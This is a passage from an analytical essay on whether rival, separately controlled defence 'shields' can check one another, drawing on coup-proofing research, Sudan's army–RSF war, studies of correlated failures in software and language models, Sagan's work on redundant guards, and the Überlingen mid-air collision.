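*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance their militaries with other security forces, but that these rulers don't face fewer attempts. Creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt the following year.

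De Bruin found only weak correlations between military strength and either the number of other forces a ruler creates or the success of coups, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. This is some evidence that the size of the army doesn't explain the result on coup success. But the result may depend on which forces count as counterweights. Gutmann, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, praised the dataset but wanted to see how the results for coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing. His own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups.

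The finding on attempts matters for the shields because much of the hope for them rests on deterrence. De Bruin did not find that countries with counterweights have fewer coup attempts, as they should if counterweights deter plotters. Counterweights may still deter some plotters, because a ruler in unusual danger is more likely both to create one and to face a coup, which could hide the benefit.

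### Why the guards resist

A counterweight could defeat a coup in two ways. It could make plotting harder, because officers of one army often meet without arousing suspicion, while commanders of separate forces rarely do. Or it could give some armed people a reason to fight the plotters. De Bruin compared these explanations in sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed and four succeeded. The reasons to fight mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating a plot.

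The guards' reasons for defending the ruler are largely selfish. A new regime has to worry that the old ruler's guard will help him return, so it may well disband the guard, and it can't easily make a believable promise not to. Suppose the guard has a 20% chance of surviving under the new regime if it stands aside, and none if it resists and loses. Its commander then does better to resist whenever resistance has more than a 20% chance of saving the ruler, whether or not the commander likes the ruler or believes in the constitution.

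This supports the case for several shields. B's controller might likewise fight a captured A, because whoever took over A would have little use for an independent B once the port had fallen. The same reasoning suggests that a check can fail if the plotters can offer the guard's commander a secure place in the new regime, because the guard may then join them.

Resistance may also work better among soldiers than it would among machines. Many coups depend on convincing everyone that the plotters have already won, so even a small force that keeps shooting can make other soldiers hesitate or change sides. Launching B's interceptors would have no such effect on A's, so B and C would have to destroy or disable A's interceptors.

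### What a new force can provoke

An army may resent a new force that takes its money and status, and may expect the ruler to use that force against it. The Strategy Bridge describes De Bruin's comparison of four rulers who built such forces. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and kept power. Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana created a presidential guard and Modibo Keita in Mali created a popular militia, but soldiers overthrew Nkrumah in 1966 and Keita in 1968.

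Across the whole dataset, new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. De Bruin found no statistically significant link between coup attempts and new presidential guards or militarized police. Guards may still raise the risk, as Nkrumah's fall suggests. Dividing the data by type leaves fewer cases of each, which makes a link harder to detect.

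De Bruin acknowledges that she can't show that the new forces caused the coup attempts. Rulers may create new forces when a coup is already more likely. For example, one year in five might be tense, with a coup attempt following 10% of tense years and 1% of quiet ones. If rulers created new forces in 20% of tense years and 2% of quiet ones, attempts would follow about 7.4% of the years with a new force and 2.5% of the others, even if the new forces had no effect. There is some evidence that danger leads to counterbalancing. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) finds that dictators are moderately more likely to increase it after a failed coup.

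Even so, the first year could plausibly be dangerous. A new guard may have few weapons and little training, but it becomes harder to defeat each month, so officers who want to remove the ruler have a reason to act before it is ready. Three controllers with finished shields would have the same reason to act against a fourth that had just started building one.

A counterweight also gives the losing side of a coup something to fight with. De Bruin (2019) notes in *Will there be blood?* that just under half of all coup attempts involve deaths, but few become civil wars. An armed counterweight makes escalation to civil war more likely. In the Dominican Republic, a 1963 coup removed the president without bloodshed. When some officers tried to restore him in 1965, others fought back, and the attempt became a civil war.

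A counterweight could make a ruler safer while putting the country at greater risk. In an invented example, the chance of a coup attempt without a counterweight is 4% a year, and half of attempts succeed while 2% lead to civil war. With a counterweight, the chance of an attempt rises to 6% in the first year and then returns to 4%, but the share of attempts that succeed falls to 30% and the share that lead to civil war rises to 10%. Over twenty years, the ruler's risk of being overthrown in a coup drops from 33% to 22%, while the country's risk of civil war rises from 1.6% to about 8%.

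Counterbalancing can also make a country's forces worse at fighting anyone else, according to earlier research that De Bruin cites. For shields, that would mean missing a pathogen because they were monitoring one another.

### Bashir's praetorian guard

Sudan's war began as a fight between the army and a force that the country's former ruler had used to counter the army. Verhoeven's *Surviving revolution and democratisation* (2023) draws on more than a hundred interviews with soldiers over more than a decade, and on interviews with spies, paramilitaries and politicians. The army overthrew civilian governments in 1958, 1969 and 1989, and an officer became president each time. Each president then distrusted the comrades who had put him in power, so he strengthened other security services, which angered the army. The army eventually helped topple two of these presidents, Jaafar Nimeiri in 1985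 and Omar al-Bashir in 2019.

Bashir's counterweight was the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). It grew out of the Janjaweed, militias that fought beside the army in a campaign of mass killing in Darfur, western Sudan, from 2003. The political scientist Brandon Bolte describes how the militia leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, gained power by resisting disarmament. A 2006 peace agreement required the Janjaweed to disarm, and Hemedti's faction revolted. The government weakened the faction, then bought its loyalty with weapons and money, and later reorganized it into the RSF. Bashir removed the RSF from the intelligence service's command and considered it his "praetorian guard" against an army coup.

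The guard did not protect Bashir. In 2019 Hemedti joined the army's Abdel Fattah al-Burhan in overthrowing him, and the two took the top positions on the new ruling council. Hemedti had found a place in the next regime, so he had little reason to resist the coup. In October 2021 the two men staged another coup and removed the civilians they had shared power with. For more than two years, Sudan's separately commanded forces colluded more than they checked each other.

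### Ten years or two

Bashir's fall left two autonomous armed forces in the capital, Khartoum, with unclear lines of authority, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ambivalence About Sudan’s Conflict* (2023). Burhan formally commanded both, as the German research institute GIGA points out, but Hemedti had about 100,000 fighters and his own income from gold. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *The Conflict between the Sudanese Army and the RSF* argues that the army leaders' refusal to accept a parallel army outside their control caused the war more than personal rivalry did.

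In December 2022, a framework agreement for a return to civilian rule called for merging the RSF into the army. According to Reuters reporters Abdelaziz, Eltahir and Lewis, the army and the RSF then argued over the terms. Hemedti wanted the merger to take ten years, while Burhan's deputy wanted two. Burhan insisted that Hemedti report to him, and Hemedti replied that only an elected parliament could decide the chain of command.

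If Hemedti's fighters had moved to the army at a steady pace, he would still have had 80,000 after two years under his own timetable and none under the army's. Once Burhan commanded them all, nothing could have made him keep any promise about Hemedti's future. But the longer timetable would have left Burhan sharing the capital with a rival army for most of a decade. A diplomat involved in the talks thought there was still room for agreement, but neither man wanted to back down first.

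### The week before 15 April 2023

On 8 April the two generals met at a farm outside Khartoum. Burhan asked Hemedti to stop moving troops into the capital and to withdraw from al-Fasher in Darfur. Hemedti asked for Egyptian forces to leave the Merowe air base because he feared that Egypt, Burhan's ally, might use them against him. Mediators thought the two had agreed to calm the situation. The generals planned to talk again the next day but never did.

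Each side then prepared in ways that gave the other good reason to worry. Military sources told Abdelaziz and colleagues that the air force spent more than a week studying the locations of RSF camps and that senior generals formed a committee to plan for a conflict. The RSF was moving more and more gunmen into camps around Khartoum, including Soba in the south of the city. Either side could have called its preparations defensive, but the air force would have needed the same locations for a surprise attack, and the RSF would have needed the same gunmen to seize the capital.

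At 10 a.m. on 15 April, mediators were waiting for both men at the presidential offices, but shooting had started at Soba at about 8:30. An adviser to Hemedti said the first volleys woke the RSF's troops, who looked over the walls and saw army cannons. The Conversation instead reports that the RSF attacked the airstrip at Merowe in the early hours. Reuters could not establish who fired first.

A third group may also have wanted a fight. Hemedti's adviser and civilian politicians accused Bashir's supporters inside the army of turning the two forces against each other to stop the return to civilian rule. Reuters couldn't establish whether they had done so. The accusation helps the RSF's case, but the alleged scheme resembles a danger with separate defence systems, which is that someone might provoke two of them into fighting by making an attack look likely.

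Burhan and Hemedti both wanted power, had already overthrown two governments together, and had a real dispute over the merger, so the war was not purely a collision. Still, the deployments had many features of a security dilemma, and each general had reason to fear waiting. The most likely explanation seems to be that the dispute made war possible and the fear of a first strike made it start that week.

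### A war in its fourth year

Neither side won quickly. By the end of 2023 the RSF had conquered most of Darfur and taken Wad Medani, a city where many people from Khartoum had sought refuge, according to the International Crisis Group. ACLED's *Two years of war in Sudan* (2025) reports that the army announced full control of the capital on 26 March 2025.

By late November 2026, the army was advancing toward Darfur and senior RSF commanders were changing sides almost every week, many bringing hundreds of fighters. ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) puts the death toll at nearly 60,000, although aid groups warn that it could be much higher. The war has driven about 13 million people from their homes and pushed parts of the country into famine. The RSF was losing ground but was far from defeated, and it was gaining territory near the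 Ethiopian border.

Foreign support has probably prolonged the war. Egypt and Saudi Arabia back the army. UN experts and others say the United Arab Emirates (UAE) backs the RSF, which the UAE denies. Representatives of 27 countries met in Geneva in October, and *US stresses there is no military solution to Sudan war* (Aldroubi, 2026) reports calls for a humanitarian truce. The UAE left the American-led mediation group on 2 December because the group's members couldn't agree on priorities, according to The Rio Times' *UAE Quits US-Led Sudan Peace Group* (2026), and no truce was in sight.

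### One master or several

Counterbalancing forces usually serve one ruler, who pays them, chooses their commanders and sets them against one another. A, B and C would have no such ruler, which changes what we can learn about shields from De Bruin's findings.

The motive to resist a coup is the part of the argument that applies best to separate states, because it comes from the fear of losing one's position under a new regime. A state would have even more to lose than a presidential guard. But unlike a guard stationed in the palace, a state can stay out of the coup and protect its own territory.

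A ruler can forbid two commanders to meet, but the shields' controllers would have to talk constantly to avoid accidents, so the barriers to plotting would mostly disappear. De Bruin's research suggests that losing them is tolerable, since they did little to defeat coups, but it would make collusion easier.

Resentment over money and status should matter less, since B's budget doesn't come out of A's. The motive to strike a new force while it is weak doesn't depend on a common ruler, so the first-year risk may well remain. Deploying the original three shields simultaneously would reduce that risk for them, but not for a replacement for one that the others had destroyed.

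The danger of escalation probably remains and may get worse. While Bashir ruled, he could at least try to settle quarrels between his forces. The war came four years after his fall, when the army and the RSF had separate leaders and there was no one above them whom both would obey. This makes Sudan after 2019 a closer match for the shields than most of De Bruin's cases. But it is a single country, and it stands out because the arrangement failed so badly. The generals were also competing for control of one state, while A, B and C would each have a country of their own.

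A larger gap is that De Bruin's study counts a counterweight as successful if the ruler keeps power, even if he is a murderous dictator. She also leaves out self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes more power, although a controller who turns a shield on the public would be doing something very similar. The lower success rate of coups is therefore evidence that rival forces can stop one another from taking over, but not that they protect anybody else. In Darfur, for example, the army and the Janjaweed carried out killings together.

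Sudan also shows the risk of binding the shields with shared rules after their controllers have built them. Any plan that asks B to give up its independence before A does would recreate Sudan's dispute over whether to merge its forces in two years or ten. The small, inspected exchanges that Jervis recommends would suit the locks better.

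## Whether several safeguards fail independently

Rival forces in one capital usually turn on one another because their commanders want power. A shield could fail even with honest controllers if its rules misclassify an event. Supporters of several shields hope that one will catch an attack that another misses, but this works only if the shields rarely miss the same attacks.

### What three shields can catch

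Suppose that each of three shields misses 10% of real threats and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless events, and that their errors are unrelated. If any one shield may act alone, a threat gets through only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But any of the three can also launch in response to a harmless event, so false alarms become about three times as common as with one shield.

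| Who must classify the event as a threat | Threats missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single shield | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | about 3% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | about 0.03% |
| All three | 27% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three shields to agree is better on both counts than relying on one. The same k-of-n rule that guards against captured controllers also guards against honest mistakes.

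Harmless events would probably far outnumber attacks, as friendly flights did over Iraq. If there were a thousand harmless events for every attack, three shields that could each act alone would launch wrongly about 30 times per attack. Under the two-of-three rule, they would launch wrongly about once for every three attacks.

When any shield may act alone, only one shield launches in 99% of false alarms. The other two have classified the event as harmless, which is how the collision over the insecticide began. Real attacks could cause the same trouble. All three shields recognise 73% of them, all three miss 0.1%, and they disagree on the other 27%. If A launched against a real pathogen, B might destroy A's interceptors because B's rule had classified the mist as pest control.

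### The unilateralist's curse

The rise in false alarms is an instance of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the unilateralist's curse. They describe a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some action alone. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, with some random error. If a harmful action has a probability *p* of looking good to any one member, the chance that at least one of *N* members takes it is

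1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 1% and three members, this gives the 3% in the table. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is as large as a typical error in the estimates. A single member would wrongly act about 16% of the time, and at least one member of a group of four would do so about half the time. Nobody in the group is selfish or biased, but the member with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, even if the average estimate is accurate.

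One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The reverse problem arises when everyone has to agree, because the most pessimistic member can block a good action.

One remedy is to pool evidence before acting. If there's no time for that, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each member demand stronger evidence as the group grows. For the shields, suppose that each rule gives every event a threat score, and that the scores of harmless and dangerous events both follow bell curves. The controllers could raise their thresholds until the three shields together had a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same as a single shield. Each would then miss about 18% of threats, but all three would miss only 0.6%, compared with 10%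 for a single shield. However, in roughly 45% of real attacks, some shields would detect the threat and others would miss it. Rivals might also refuse to raise their thresholds, since a controller who does so has to trust the others to notice an attack on its own people.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the general argument, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support a rule of conforming to the group. A lone dissenter is sometimes right. In the example, 2.7% of attacks are recognised by only one shield, and requiring a second shield to agree would leave those attacks unanswered. The case for dissent seems weaker, though, when acting alone means launching weapons over a city that two rivals also patrol.

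### When a tenth of the misses share a cause

Now suppose that a tenth of each shield's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a pathogen missing from a library they share. Each shield still misses 10% of threats, but 1% of threats now get past all three because of the shared cause. Unrelated misses bring the total to about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% when all the misses were independent. Three shields now miss about nine times fewer threats than one shield does, instead of a hundred times fewer.

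Adding more shields hardly helps. Ten shields with the same weakness would still miss about 1% of threats, while false alarms would rise to nearly 10% if any shield could act alone and their false alarms were independent. An attacker who discovered the weakness would use it every time, so much more than 1% of real attacks could get through.

Shared false alarms weaken the two-of-three rule more than shared misses do. Shared misses raise the miss rate from 2.8% to 3.3%. If a tenth of false alarms have a common cause, wrongful joint launches become about four times as common, at 0.12% of harmless events. When the cause is shared, all the shields would raise the alarm, so no conflicting reading would give a reason to question the launch.

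### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of critical software together and taking the majority's answer, a method called N-version programming. Estimates of its benefits assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson doubted this, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, and tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

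Students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple missile defence, based on a problem from an aerospace company. The program read simulated radar reflections, decided whether they came from a threat, and signalled whether to launch an interceptor. This is close to what a shield's classifying rule would do. The students worked from one carefully checked specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment.

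Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

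The shared errors came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults either, since every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both.

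Voting would still have helped a good deal. An average program failed about 700 times in a million cases. The published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail together about 37 times in a million, a rate 19 times lower. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about once in a million. Knight and Leveson warned against concluding that the method doesn't work. They argued that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

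The programs were short, at most about a thousand lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, one of the most experienced programmers made several of the common errors. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded that some critics had misdescribed it.

Independence is also hard to establish by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Even for the modest figures here, the three shields together would have to stop about 3,000 realistic attacks without a miss before the controllers could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in a thousand. The controllers would have to simulate nearly all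 of these attacks, and a simulation contains only the threats its designers thought of.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. Shields would probably also use AI to classify events. Three rival states might buy or train different models and reasonably expect them to have different weaknesses.

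The evidence so far is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, with more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

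*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure for legal questions, with the models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so voting discarded correct answers that a minority had found. For shields, this is an argument for letting a minority act against a threat, though the same permission would let a mistaken minority launch.

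A shield's rule has only two answers, so if A and B are both wrong about a swarm, they necessarily give the same wrong answer. The important figure is therefore how often they are wrong about the same swarm. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Correlations between human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

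If the shields' misses were as strongly correlated as those forecasts, B would miss 79% of the threats that A missed, instead of 10%. With a correlation of 0.2, which is in the human range, B would miss 28% of them, so a second shield would be worth much more.

Choosing less similar models may reduce shared failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected ordinary written answers from 38 models and measured how much one model's text helps to compress another's, which it does more when the two share patterns. On ten unrelated benchmarks, even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would predict, but the excess was 48% smaller than among the most similar pairs. Similarity in what the answers meant barely predicted shared failures, so two models can seem different to a reader and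 still make the same mistakes.

Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group of dissimilar models performs better, and none of these studies tested classifiers of radar signals or airborne particles. Shields with different sensors might share fewer errors than language models trained on similar text. But a controller can't assume that models fail independently just because they came from different companies.

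### How extra guards can reduce security

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this kind of reasoning to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11, 2001, attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure and described three ways this might happen.

The first is common-mode failure, which Sagan illustrated with aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that all the engines stop, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose that on any flight an engine has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping and a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal fire. With one engine, about 1,010 flights in a million end in disaster. With two engines, about 21 do, and with four, about 40, nearly all because of fires. At a nuclear site, an extra guard might be working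 for terrorists. Someone hostile could likewise gain control of an extra shield.

The second is shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a note by the design researcher Don Norman, suggests that shirking may have contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but apparently nobody noticed that some switches were upside down.

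*Redundant Automation Monitoring* measured the effect in an experiment. People who shared the job of watching an automated system made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of its failures than people who worked alone, so the team did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, the difference disappeared and the team did better than one person. Software doesn't slacken in this way, but A's engineers may be slower to replace a worn air sampler if they expect B and C to catch whatever A misses. Publishing each shield's record of misses would give its engineers the equivalent of individual feedback.

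Overcompensation is the third danger. People who feel safer take more risks, as drivers may do when they wear seat belts. A government protected by three shields might license more laboratories to work on dangerous pathogens. Norman adds that dedicated workers often defeat precautions that slow them down, for example by propping locked doors open. Operators who need outside approval before every exercise might similarly bypass the locks on their interceptors.

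High-reliability theorists, who study organizations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, have a higher opinion of duplication. According to *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, they think overlapping duties can greatly improve reliability, because individual people and parts will inevitably fail.

### A radar plane that gave no warning

On 14 April 1994, people with overlapping duties failed to stop a mistake over northern Iraq. Two American F-15 fighters were searching a no-fly zone, and controllers in an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, were responsible for warning and directing them. The AWACS crew knew that two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were in the zone, but the fighter pilots did not, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress.

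The pilots twice told the AWACS that they had unknown contacts on radar, and nobody aboard told them that friendly helicopters were nearby. Each pilot then flew past once, probably too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot took them for Iraqi Hinds and asked the second pilot to confirm. The second pilot couldn't identify them but didn't say so. The helicopter crews were on another radio frequency and couldn't hear the conversation. Each pilot fired one missile, and all 26 people aboard the helicopters died.

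Several people could have prevented the attack on the helicopters. One AWACS controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, another handled those inside it, and a senior director supervised both. An officer on the same plane had the authority to call off the attack. Each of them may have assumed that somebody else was looking after the helicopters, as Sagan's account of shirking would predict.

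The Air Force's inquiry, however, blamed unclear guidance, misunderstood responsibilities and poor coordination between Army helicopters and Air Force flights, as well as mistakes by the AWACS crew and the pilots. GAO doesn't describe the failure as shirking, and diligent people will also leave a task undone if they don't know it is theirs. Within a day, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily flight plan and defined the AWACS crew's responsibilities more clearly, measures that address confusion more than laziness. Whether the cause was shirking or confusion, the right information existed but did not reach whoever was about to fire, as with the Patriots in 2003.

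### Bunn's reply and Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied to Sagan the same year in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. According to Navid Ghaffarzadegan's summary, Bunn focused on what raises or lowers each guard's effectiveness as the force grows. A force's strength is the number of guards multiplied by the effectiveness of each. The dangers Sagan describes therefore make a larger force weaker only if each guard's effectiveness falls faster than the number of guards rises.

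Other critics thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers, or doubted that extra guards are redundant in the engineering sense. A plane's second engine might keep it in the air if the first fails, but one guard may not be able to hold off an attack without the others.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a computer simulation to test the three dangers Sagan described. In an earlier conference version, a site needs ten guards but has eight, so its administrators start hiring. If nothing else changes, security rises to the desired level and stays there. Ghaffarzadegan then added the three dangers, first separately and then together.

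Hiring more guards backfired because of common-mode failure. Managers could vet and supervise only ten guards properly, so as the force grew, more infiltrators got in and helped the terrorists. Security rose for a while, then fell before it reached the desired level. The administrators responded by hiring still more guards, which reduced it further.

Shirking alone wasted guards without lowering security in the long run, but it worsened the infiltration problem because the administrators hired more people to get the same strength. On the simulation's assumptions, a site with 20% more guards than it needs has only 84% of the strength it had before, since each guard is only 70% as effective. Returning to full strength takes about 75% more guards than the original number. Ghaffarzadegan's administrators have the money to keep hiring until they get there. A government with a fixed budget might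 stop at 20%, and shirking would then make the site less secure.

Overcompensation also backfired in combination with infiltration. The administrators took on more risky facilities whenever security seemed good, until even weak terrorists became a serious threat and infiltration could easily harm the site. Ghaffarzadegan counts the results as support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

The simulation contains no data from real sites, and enlarging the force backfires in it partly because Ghaffarzadegan fixed the managers' capacity to supervise. When that capacity grew along with the force, security stayed close to the desired level. This seems the most useful lesson for shields, but applying it could require many inspections. If every controller inspects every other, three shields need six sets of inspections and ten need ninety.

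### Fewer shared failures, more disagreements

Similar safeguards share more failures, so the obvious remedy is to make them as different as possible. Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore explain the advantage for armed forces in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (2012). Bad winter weather may ground the aircraft that attack enemy tanks while friendly tanks keep fighting. In spring, mud may stop the tanks while the aircraft fly again. If two units each succeed 90% of the time and their failures are unrelated, at least one will succeed 99% of the time. If one always works when the other fails, at least one will succeed every time.

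Shield A could rely on radar, B on air samplers and C on cameras, and separate teams could write their rules. Fog would then blind C without affecting A. But shields that make different mistakes will also disagree more often. If each shield still misses 10% of threats, the figures for real attacks are as follows.

| How the shields' misses are related | All three miss the attack | The shields disagree |
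|---|---|---|
| All have the same cause | 10% | 0% |
| Half have a shared cause | 5% | 14% |
| A tenth have a shared cause | 1.1% | 25% |
| Unrelated | 0.1% | 27% |
| Never miss the same attack | 0% | 30% |

Most of the increase in disagreement comes when shields first start to differ. Going from identical shields to shields that share half their misses cuts the attacks that get past all of them from 10% to 5%, but creates disputes over 14% of attacks. Going from sharing a tenth of their misses to sharing none cuts the attacks that get through by a factor of ten and adds only a few more disputes. Partly different shields may therefore be a poor compromise, because they produce many of the disputes and still share serious blind spots.

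The harm a disagreement does depends on whether the shields must vote before launching. If they must, diversity is almost entirely good, because shields that never miss the same attack would always have at least two votes out of three for stopping a real one. If each shield can launch alone, every disagreement risks a collision, and the controllers may be tempted to make the shields' rules more alike to prevent this. The shields would then disagree less often but be easier to defeat with a single trick.

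Sharing evidence could reduce disagreements without making the rules identical. If A's air samplers detect something odd, B could apply its own rule to the readings. But false readings from a captured or faulty A could then cause errors in the other shields too. Ten minutes may also be too short to share the evidence, and by then two shields may already have given the pest-control drones opposite orders.

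## The Überlingen collision and contradictory safety commands

Airline crews have received opposite orders from two safety systems, once with fatal results. On 1 July 2002 an air traffic controller ordered a Russian Tupolev to descend. As the order ended, the synthetic voice of the plane's collision-warning system said "climb". The crew descended and hit a Boeing cargo plane above Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the events from radar, flight recorders and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-warning computer.

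### Controllers and TCAS

Air traffic controllers on the ground use radar to see where aircraft are and printed flight strips to see each one's planned route, and crews normally have to follow their radio instructions. In the airspace over Überlingen, a controller had to keep two aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) apart horizontally. A computer was supposed to warn the controller when two aircraft were about to come too close.

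The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is the airliner equipment that gave the false alerts near Washington. It works independently of ground equipment. Each unit works out the distance, direction and height of nearby aircraft from their transponders' replies, and calculates every second how soon each will reach its closest point. At cruising height, it gives the pilots a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before that point so they can look for the other aircraft. If the danger remains, it gives a resolution advisory at about 35 seconds, with a spoken command to climb or descend. The pilots then switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

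Two aircraft on a collision course could still collide if both climbed, so their TCAS units coordinate. The first unit to choose a direction sends the other a message ruling out that direction, and the other selects the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. This rule is arbitrary, but it works because both units can read both numbers and apply it in the same way.

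This tie-break is a **precedence rule**, an advance agreement on which system to obey when two give conflicting commands. Usually the units don't need it, because they choose directions that keep the flight paths from crossing. Over Überlingen, the Boeing's reported height was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev's, so the units advised the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

### The last fifty seconds

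The Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and the Boeing from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Zurich controlled both flights because Swiss controllers manage that part of German airspace. At 21:26:36 UTC the Zurich controller let the Boeing climb to 36,000 feet, where the Tupolev was already flying. The Boeing reached that height at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later, the Tupolev's crew called Zurich for the first time and reported the same height. The aircraft were still about 120 kilometres apart, on paths crossing at a right angle, and one routine instruction would have separated them. The controller didn't notice the conflict for more than four minutes.

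| Time (UTC) | Distance apart | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 18 km | Both TCAS units issue a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 16 km | The controller begins ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 13 km | The order ends; TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 21:35:03 | 11 km | The controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
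| 21:35:10 | 8 km | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 21:35:19 | 5 km | The Boeing's pilots report a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | 3 km | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and could see its lights. The captain, an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls, ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. When the TCAS voice called "climb", a copilot with no assigned duties said, "It says 'climb'." The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second order interrupted the discussion, and the copilot later repeated his reminder without effect.

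The BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. The captain may have trusted controllers more than the device, or may not have realised that the other aircraft had probably received the opposite advisory. The BFU can't tell which, but finds the decision to follow the controller understandable from the captain's position.

The controller then added that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right. It was actually at ten o'clock, ahead and to the left, and the captain seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky. The report's appendices, which begin with the map *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, include a chart of the final minute that records the navigator saying the other aircraft was going below them. The crew were also descending, so this should have alarmed them, but nobody acted on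 it.

The Boeing's copilot had left for the lavatory twelve seconds before the first warning. The captain began the TCAS descent alone, within two seconds. Both aircraft were on the same radio frequency, so the captain could have heard Zurich tell the Tupolev to descend. But that message ended just as the Boeing's own advisory sounded, and the BFU doubts that the captain understood it. The pilots reported their descent after 23 seconds, as soon as the frequency was free.

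Neither crew could have judged the danger by eye in time. The aircraft were closing at about 365 metres a second in the dark. An aircraft on a collision course hardly seems to move or grow until the last few seconds. The Boeing's pilot pushed the nose fully down about two seconds before impact, and the Tupolev's pilot pulled up about one second before.

### What was missing in Zurich

Two controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15. The roster didn't allow this, though managers had tolerated it for years. The remaining controller had to plan the traffic, direct it and do part of a supervisor's job. That controller also had to guide a delayed Airbus into nearby Friedrichshafen airport from a second workstation with its own screen, scale and radio frequency.

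Technicians were changing the flight-data system that night, and their work disabled the visual conflict alert. The alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, when a normal instruction could still have kept the aircraft safely apart. Nobody had told the controller that the alert was off. The controllers hadn't read the notices about the work, which didn't explain its effects anyway.

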